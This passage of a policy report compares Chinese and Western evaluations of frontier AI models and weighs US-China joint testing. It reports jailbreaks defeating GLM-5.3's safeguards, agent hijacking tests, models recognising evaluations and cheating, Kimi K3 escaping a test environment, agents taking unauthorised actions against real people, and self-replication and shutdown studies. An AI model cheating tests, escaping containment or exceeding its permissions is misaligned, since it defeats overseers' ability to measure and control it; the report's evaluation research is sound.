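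Foreign tests of Chinese models do not fill the gap. UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes sensitive biology questions. However, it measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A detailed but wrong answer would count against the model's safeguards, although it might not help an attacker.

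UK AISI has also tested removing hazardous material before training, a safeguard that Tse and colleagues favour in the open-weight framework. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. Protein models are specialised tools, so the finding may not carry over to chatbots, but it is a reason to test the safeguard after hostile retraining.

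### Secret expertise, money and staff

UK AISI can draw on classified government information more easily than a university can. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It does not publish the details of its most dangerous tasks, and outsiders can't tell how much classified information goes into its tests.

The American government also holds secret information about Chinese AI. A report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex, and in the public findings the committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. The committee is arguing for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, so its warning is not a neutral technical judgement. The existence of the annex also does not show that CAISI uses intelligence in its tests.

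Chinese state institutes with cybersecurity skills may do similar work. When the minister of state security warned about advanced American models in September, he could have been relying on secret Chinese tests or just on what American companies had published. No public evidence shows which.

Budgets and staff are hard to compare. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but that figure is well out of date. In February 2026 it announced that a coalition it belongs to had raised £27 million for alignment research, but that money goes to outside projects, so it doesn't show how much UK AISI spends on testing. Concordia AI's plan to hire seven people in spring 2026 suggests a smaller operation. No comparable staff numbers are available for the evaluation teams at the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT.

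Even METR, a well-known evaluator, says its limited capacity causes delays and gaps in coverage. As of its May 2026 update, the newest Chinese model with a published time horizon was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

### Who lets others check the work?

Chinese researchers publish enough detail that outsiders can check some of their results more easily than British ones. The Shanghai laboratory publishes many of its instructions, Fudan describes its agent in detail, and the Beijing institute has released its benchmark. UK AISI's trends report, by contrast, mostly combines results from many models and is not meant to compare named developers.

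CAISI uses both public and private tests. Before it evaluates an open-weight model, it reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that it has set the model up properly. Chinese evaluators could easily do the same.

Chinese and foreign evaluators already share Inspect, a British software package. The Shanghai laboratory used it in 2025, and CAISI used it to rebuild an American benchmark. Sharing the software makes disagreements easier to investigate because testers can exchange files and logs in the same format.

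METR publishes a dated list of changes to its time horizons, including a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake. The Shanghai laboratory keeps a change log too, but its latest report contradicts itself on whether any model got past a firewall.

### What did foreign governments find in Chinese models?

The American government's first major evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), reported that the models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

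In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier but had become cheap for its ability. It cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Later tests by several organisations produced broadly similar estimates of the gap:

| Model | Tester and subject | Closest American match or estimate | Gap |
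|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, released in August, is six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). METR found something similar a year earlier, judging that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024.

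CAISI calculates a model's overall ability with a method from exam marking, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ converts the difference into a number between zero and one. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task.

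On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. A gap of eight months can make a large practical difference while models are improving quickly.

### Kimi K3 and the GLM models

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber skills. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on it, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

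Kimi K3 did better in "The Last Ones", where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack but not how reliably, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of anything from below 1 to about 45 per cent.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Shanghai laboratory had reported in February that none of the models it tested completed any of its chained attacks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks, budgets and models, but by July the February result was clearly no longer a reliable guide to what models could do.

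CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks without an openly criminal purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

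China's official chatbot tests would probably miss GLM-5.2's cyber problem, because the model mostly refuses requests with obvious criminal intent. An agent test would reveal the problem, but asking more forbidden questions might not.

The stronger GLM-5.3 drew more criticism. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests, because the model's weights are public. Z.AI's model card gives no safeguard scores.

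### When two sides test the same model

The sharpest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results showed it performing on par with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's showed it matching one that was about eight months old. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks for its report. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made the model look weak.

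| Benchmark in CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Moving software to another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's model had seen some public questions in training. But that cannot be the whole story, because the hacking challenges come from a public platform and the gap there is even larger than on the private test. Difficulty probably matters too. Both models are close to the maximum on the science questions, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. (CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, so it is less certain than the others.)

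Concordia AI's monitoring platform relies on public benchmarks. If its Capability Scores give a lot of weight to the easier ones, the platform could make Chinese models look closer to the American frontier than they are on long or unfamiliar tasks.

Concordia AI separately assessed a later version of V4 Pro and rated its dangerous abilities below those of the best models, which fits the foreign results better. On UK AISI's long network attack test, the earlier version had done worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

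The Chinese and foreign results for GLM-5.2 are very close. Z.AI's model card reports a score of 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and the joint British and American assessment reports 24 per cent. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave a lower score of 21.4 per cent, possibly because CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect. That three-point difference is small compared with the lead of the best American models over GLM-5.2.

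This agreement is good evidence that a Chinese company can measure cyber skills to an international standard. But Z.AI published the score only with its next model. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results for cyber skills, agent security or safeguards, so foreign governments were the first to publish the information that defenders needed.

Tests of self-replication are harder to compare. UK AISI reports that success rates on its simplified tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Fudan's best results were higher, probably because its tasks supplied more of what an agent needed. UK AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

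### Which gaps are peculiar to China?

In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that measurement science was immature in China and worldwide, and that China's system for evaluating frontier risks was behind that of the United States. The evidence since then supports both judgements, though all evaluators share some of the most serious problems.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In July UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Irregular found that the model got some correct answers by cheating. Testers in any country will miss such cheating if they look only at the final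 score.

Containing the models is also a shared problem. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment developed by UK AISI, according to the American firm Frontier Security, and models from several American companies had recently escaped from other environments (The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026)). UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened security and says more work remains.

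Foreign evaluators have also run out of hard tests in some areas. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. CAISI did not measure what GLM-5.2 could do with its trained refusals removed, and Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek also omitted this test.

The lack of published uplift studies is more specific to Chinese evaluators, at least compared with Britain. So is the state's limited use of its powers to address the most serious risks, since UK AISI tests for dangerous abilities with far less legal power than Chinese regulators have. Changing that would depend more on a decision by the regulator than on a scientific advance.

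Chinese developers publish little about their safety testing, which makes the other gaps worse. Foreign evaluators can compare their results with long safety reports from some American companies, but CAISI had no developer results on safeguards to compare with its own for GLM-5.2. A Chinese evaluator has the same problem unless the developer shares its results privately.

Longer cyber tests and larger token budgets would be the easiest improvements, since Z.AI already runs demanding tests and the computing cost can be low. Biology testing would take longer to improve, even with money and official support, and newer models might come out before an uplift study finished.

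## Could Chinese evaluators contribute to joint testing, or would they mainly receive?

In joint testing, evaluators from several countries test the same models and compare methods and results. Each team has to run the same version of a model under comparable conditions, keep full records and let the others read them. Tests in several languages also need fluent speakers to check translations and mark answers. A team can do this work without leading the world in testing, as long as it shows its partners its methods.

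The international network of AI safety institutes ran three large exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its ten members include Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

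| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for cyber |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | Refusals of harmful requests, hacking | Agents facing fraud and data leaks, hacking |

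### What the exercises exposed

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics questions and got scores between 89.9 and 96.4 per cent. After sharing their code and logs, they found that they had used different methods to extract answers from the model's text and set different limits on the text's length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

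The gap on the reading test came from prompting rather than from a mistake by either team. The American team spent extra time on its prompts, had the model reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. The British team used basic instructions and got 73.3. Their partners could then see how the Americans had elicited more from the model, so joint testing passes on elicitation skill even when the subject is harmless.

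For the second exercise, members translated or checked about 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them all, and speakers of each language reviewed the answers. The reviewers found that the automatic grader made errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They also disagreed with one another, even within a single language and with detailed marking guides.

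In the cyber part, Britain ran CyBench and a private French test of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The teams agreed on their prompts in advance and all read the logs in Inspect, the British evaluation software, so they spent much less time reconciling results than in the first exercise.

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Two further models, acting as judges, disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

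The practice machines for the hacking tests also had faults. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have attributed such failures to the models.

Even the network's own account contradicts itself, much as the Shanghai laboratory's latest report does about firewalls. In the results, more random sampling makes Model E worse and leaves Model F unaffected, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. A newcomer who read the logs carefully could have caught this, so a team can be useful to its partners without the most advanced tests.

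The third exercise already used Chinese work, since about a fifth of its 156 tasks in each language came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public test set by researchers at Tsinghua University. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, which shows that a member can contribute test material without a large evaluation programme.

### Three answers to the question

Chinese evaluators could contribute their experience with Chinese open-weight models, which they use every day and which foreign governments now test regularly. They have also published tests with features that some foreign tests lack, such as up-to-date firewalls, and they can judge answers in Chinese. Agreement between a Chinese and an American team would be more convincing than agreement between two allies, because the two sides have less reason to trust or please each other.

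In 2024, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest singled out the Shanghai laboratory as a promising partner for foreign institutes. In July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative in Geneva that calls on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation abilities and benchmarks (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Former American officials argue that the United States would also learn from safety talks, gaining insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

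The case that Chinese evaluators would mainly receive starts from Sheehan and Singer's judgement that China's system for evaluating frontier risks was behind America's. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain what a weaker partner could gain. A technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test can also improve the model in ordinary use. "Think step by step" was once a prompting trick, and some developers now build it into their reasoning models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets a developer who wants a model to have that skill measure progress.

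None of these researchers concludes that China would only receive, but a sceptic could take their argument further. The best Chinese tests are already public, so a foreign institute can download them without offering anything in return, whereas the most valuable British and American tests are private. A formal exchange would therefore give China access to new tests and give its partners little they could not already get.

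This is a serious objection, but published papers leave out much of what testers need. In the network's first exercise, testers needed shared logs and weekly meetings to explain a difference in mathematics scores. Some of what China would receive is also already public. The network's first guide to good practice, finished in July 2026, includes advice on elicitation for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

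Foreigners may also benefit from what China learns. If Chinese testers get better at finding dangerous abilities, a developer is more likely to learn of them before it releases a model's weights worldwide. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because both sides gained from preventing an unauthorised detonation. The comparison is limited because better elicitation can make a model more useful to an attacker, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

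The third answer is that the balance depends on the subject, and Bucknall and colleagues make the most detailed case for it. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other strategic technologies, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. For these reasons, they consider evaluation harder to share than agreed procedures or methods for verifying claims about AI systems. But they do not rule out cooperation on evaluation, and they see much less danger in sharing general testing software, multilingual tests and research on making evaluations reliable.

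They also distinguish collaboration, in which parties work together on one project, from coordination, in which they pursue an agreed goal separately. Two governments could coordinate by testing the same open-weight model on their own computers and comparing results, without either entering the other's systems. This would largely remove the risk of sabotage, and neither would need a developer's permission.

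### Chinese-language safeguards

Chinese teams could most obviously offer language skills, but the network has already tested in Mandarin without them, with Australia handling the language in the third exercise. When a user openly asked for help with fraud, the larger model behaved safely in 56 per cent of English tasks and 38 per cent of Chinese ones. It resisted hidden instructions to leak data in 84 per cent of English tasks and 56 per cent of Chinese ones, but there were only 25 such tasks, so the gap is seven tasks.

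The smaller model sometimes appeared safer in Chinese. On ordinary tasks involving sensitive information, its pass rate was 48 per cent in Chinese and 12 per cent in English, mainly because it kept failing to use its tools properly in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, noticed a similar problem and expected some models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more competent. Multilingual testing therefore requires people who can read the whole record in the original language and tell a refusal from a failure.

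A second Mandarin team could do useful work here. Seah and colleagues report that judge models were stricter than people in Mandarin, although they were generally more lenient in other languages. Australia found that one judge disagreed with people on 65 per cent of data-leak tasks and 45 per cent of fraud tasks, yet the highest overall disagreement rate for any language in the main text is 41 per cent. Australia may have counted answers that people could not classify, which the main calculation leaves out. Chinese evaluators could mark the same records independently to find out whether this explains the gap.

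Local knowledge is a better argument for including China than language alone, since Singapore and Australia also have many Mandarin speakers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that local rules, infrastructure and institutions affect what counts as meaningful help to an attacker. An evaluator working in China is more likely to know whether a model's advice would get an attacker past the checks there.

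In return, Chinese teams would learn how their models behave in languages they seldom test. The most sensitive information to protect would be new jailbreaks that work across languages. The partners would also have to agree on what counts as harm. China's official chatbot tests penalise breaches of "core socialist values", so two competent teams could give the same political answer opposite marks. A joint test should leave out political questions and concentrate on harms both sides recognise, such as fraud or help with weapons.

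### Agents

Agents would probably be the easiest place to begin, partly because China has already contributed through the 31 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench. The network simulated its agents' tools, and in at least seven cases in the English tests, a model appeared to know that the environment was artificial. The Shanghai laboratory's experiments with malicious software and misleading memories could add more varied tests, although some of those experiments also rely on prepared cases.

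The Shanghai researchers would benefit in return, because they relied on a Gemini model to judge their agents' behaviour. The network's experience suggests that such a judge could be wrong often enough to change the results, particularly on ambiguous tasks. Jointly marking even 100 records would show how far to trust the Shanghai figures.

Most of this is fairly safe to share, since public test sets already contain many fraud and data-leak tasks. The timing is also good, because the network plans to emphasize agents in its next guidance. China would not have to join the network to take part in a test. Singapore has since run a smaller exercise on data leaks with one partner. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that both sides learned about running joint tests as well as about the agents.

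### Loss of control

Chinese researchers have the most original work to offer on loss of control, including Fudan's studies of self-replication and evaluation awareness and Fangcun AI's shutdown tests. Foreign evaluators could offer tests that cover more of the steps an escape would require, and more experience finding runs in which a model cheated.

One joint experiment could show why Fudan's agents copied themselves more successfully than British results would suggest. British testers could run Fudan's agent on the British tasks while Fudan ran a British agent on the Fudan tasks. If Fudan's agent outperformed the British agent on both sets of tasks, the British tests had probably underestimated the models. If both agents did worse on the British tasks, the tasks would explain more of the difference.

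The partners would still need to keep some things private. A polished agent that copies itself across networks could help malware writers, even if researchers built it to study AI. Detailed test scenarios can also leak into training data. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control models than in jointly evaluating the models' dangerous abilities. Shutdown controls and monitoring would therefore make a good first subject, as long as neither side had to reveal the defences of its own most advanced systems.

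### Cyberattacks

Both sides could contribute a good deal to joint testing in cyber security, but they would have to choose carefully what to share. Chinese developers know how to get the best from their own models, while Britain has lengthy attack simulations and experience with very large computing budgets. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes experts who see cyber security as a promising subject because both the US and China are vulnerable.

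The Chinese research groups would mostly receive lessons on elicitation, though this is less true of companies such as Z.AI, which already gives its models hours per task. The lessons also change quickly. In July 2025 the network found that the two models it tested gained almost nothing from using more than a million tokens. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might need more, and a year later Britain allowed up to 100 million in its longest test. A Chinese partner would therefore gain more from learning how to choose a token limit than from any particular figure.

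CyBench would be a safe first test because it is public, the Shanghai laboratory and the network have both used it, and the American government has released its own version. Rechecking the disputed firewall result from Shanghai would be a more interesting second test. If MiniMax-M2.1 did get through a firewall, however, the teams would have to report the weakness to the firewall's developers before sharing details more widely.

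Neither government is likely to share unknown software flaws, working attacks on systems in use, or a realistic copy of its power grid. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even estimating the danger to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of it. China's proposed export controls cover some tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, so they could also restrict Chinese evaluators and might need an exception for joint safety tests.

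### Biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, Chinese evaluators would mainly receive help, at least at first, because none has published anything like Britain's uplift study. A Chinese study with different participants would be valuable to everyone, but the evaluators would first need to learn how to recruit people, supervise them safely and score their work.

The partners could share much of that method without sharing dangerous material. They could agree on the size of the groups, the time allowed and the marking rules, then use a harmless microbe in place of a pathogen. Each side would learn whether a model helped its participants about as much as it helped the other side's. The harmless task might be easier than the dangerous one, so the result would be only a rough guide to the real risk.

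Questions that test knowledge of weapons are much harder to share. A list of the steps where amateurs usually fail would help a malicious group, as would a marking scheme that explains how to correct their mistakes. UK AISI reports that Canada's safety institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive biological, chemical and cyber data and details of jailbreaks. The same rule would suit a joint test with China.

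Secrecy would remove part of the benefit, because institutes in the network found their mistakes by reading one another's logs. Two governments could partly make up for this by first running the same harmless chemistry questions and checking that their software marked the answers the same way. Each could then test the same open-weight model with its own secret questions and report only whether the model passed an agreed level. If their results differed, they would know that something needed investigation, but not whether the questions, the elicitation or the marking had caused the difference.

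Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure testing environments that keep test data private. These could let one side run the other's test questions without reading them. They would need to be very reliable before any government trusted them with questions about weapons, and both sides would have to check that they had no backdoors.

### Cooperation that already exists

Scientists have cooperated much more than governments. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans. It still ranked first when Bucknall and colleagues published their study, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

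The Shanghai laboratory and the network have both used the evaluation software Inspect. The laboratory has also worked with its own package, OpenCompass. The network has used Inspect alongside Singapore's Moonshot, so its members already know how to compare results from different packages. A team familiar with both Inspect and OpenCompass could help find out whether a difference between Chinese and British scores came from the software.

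*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) shows that many of the right people already know each other. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions, including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Oskar Galeev, also of Concordia AI, was a lead writer alongside Casper and Mindermann.

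The other contributors include two people from CAICT, several more from the Shanghai laboratory, and Pan Xudong, who led Fudan's self-replication research. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group each had at least one contributor, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody from CAISI is listed. All the contributors took part as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers to joint tests.

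Chinese and foreign evaluators share priorities that include several of the hardest problems in testing. Both want harder cyber tests, uplift studies with practical thresholds, pre-release tests of whether open-weight models can be retrained for harm, and evaluations that still work when a model recognises them. Casper and Mindermann think research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Evaluators can agree more easily on what to study than on what data to share, but agreeing on what to study still gives them a common agenda.

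Participation in the *International AI Safety Report* similarly gives Chinese experts a say in how the world interprets the evidence, but it does not show how well they test models, because the report reviews existing research. China was among the 30 countries involved in the interim edition of May 2024, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has contributed to every edition since.

The claim that foreign safety institutions have adopted the Shanghai framework has much less support. It comes from the Tsinghua University web page about the tests that Liu and colleagues later updated, and the page gives no source. The network's first two exercises took place before the framework came out, and Seah and colleagues do not list the framework among the sources for the third exercise's fraud and data-leak tests.

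According to the same page, later researchers have cited the work, which is quite possible but doesn't show that any institution has adopted it. A government institute that had adopted the framework would probably use its red and yellow lines in a published procedure or evaluation. Some institution may have adopted it without announcing it, but for now the claim is not evidence of Chinese influence on foreign testing. The Tsinghua tasks in the network's exercise are much better evidence.

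### What the 2026 talks offered

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and planned a further exchange by November.

Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in New York about the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

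This was a modest offer, and an American expectation before the meeting, not an agreed programme. The two sides could exchange practices without handing over models or secret tests. Such practices resemble the agreed procedures that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to share, although the exchange could also involve sensitive elicitation techniques. The offer's emphasis on testing before release suits Chinese open-weight models well.

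Those who represent a country in talks on joint testing may not know how to test models. An American executive order in June put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models. It gave only a consulting role to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, as Tanner and colleagues explain. CAISI has its own testing agreements with leading companies, but it was unclear how these agreements would fit with the new scheme. China has a similar problem with CnAISDA, the association that represents it abroad.

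Politics could also limit the exchange. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. CAISI has promised to promote American interests in the international network, and China is building its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. CAICT's initiative could connect the two groups of evaluators or start a separate set of tests with its own members and standards.

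The incident channel gives both governments a reason to compare methods. If China warned that a model could attack company networks by itself, American officials would need to know how many attempts the testers had allowed, what tools the model had and whether anyone had checked the logs for cheating. They could judge the warning much faster if both sides had already run the same test on the same open-weight model.
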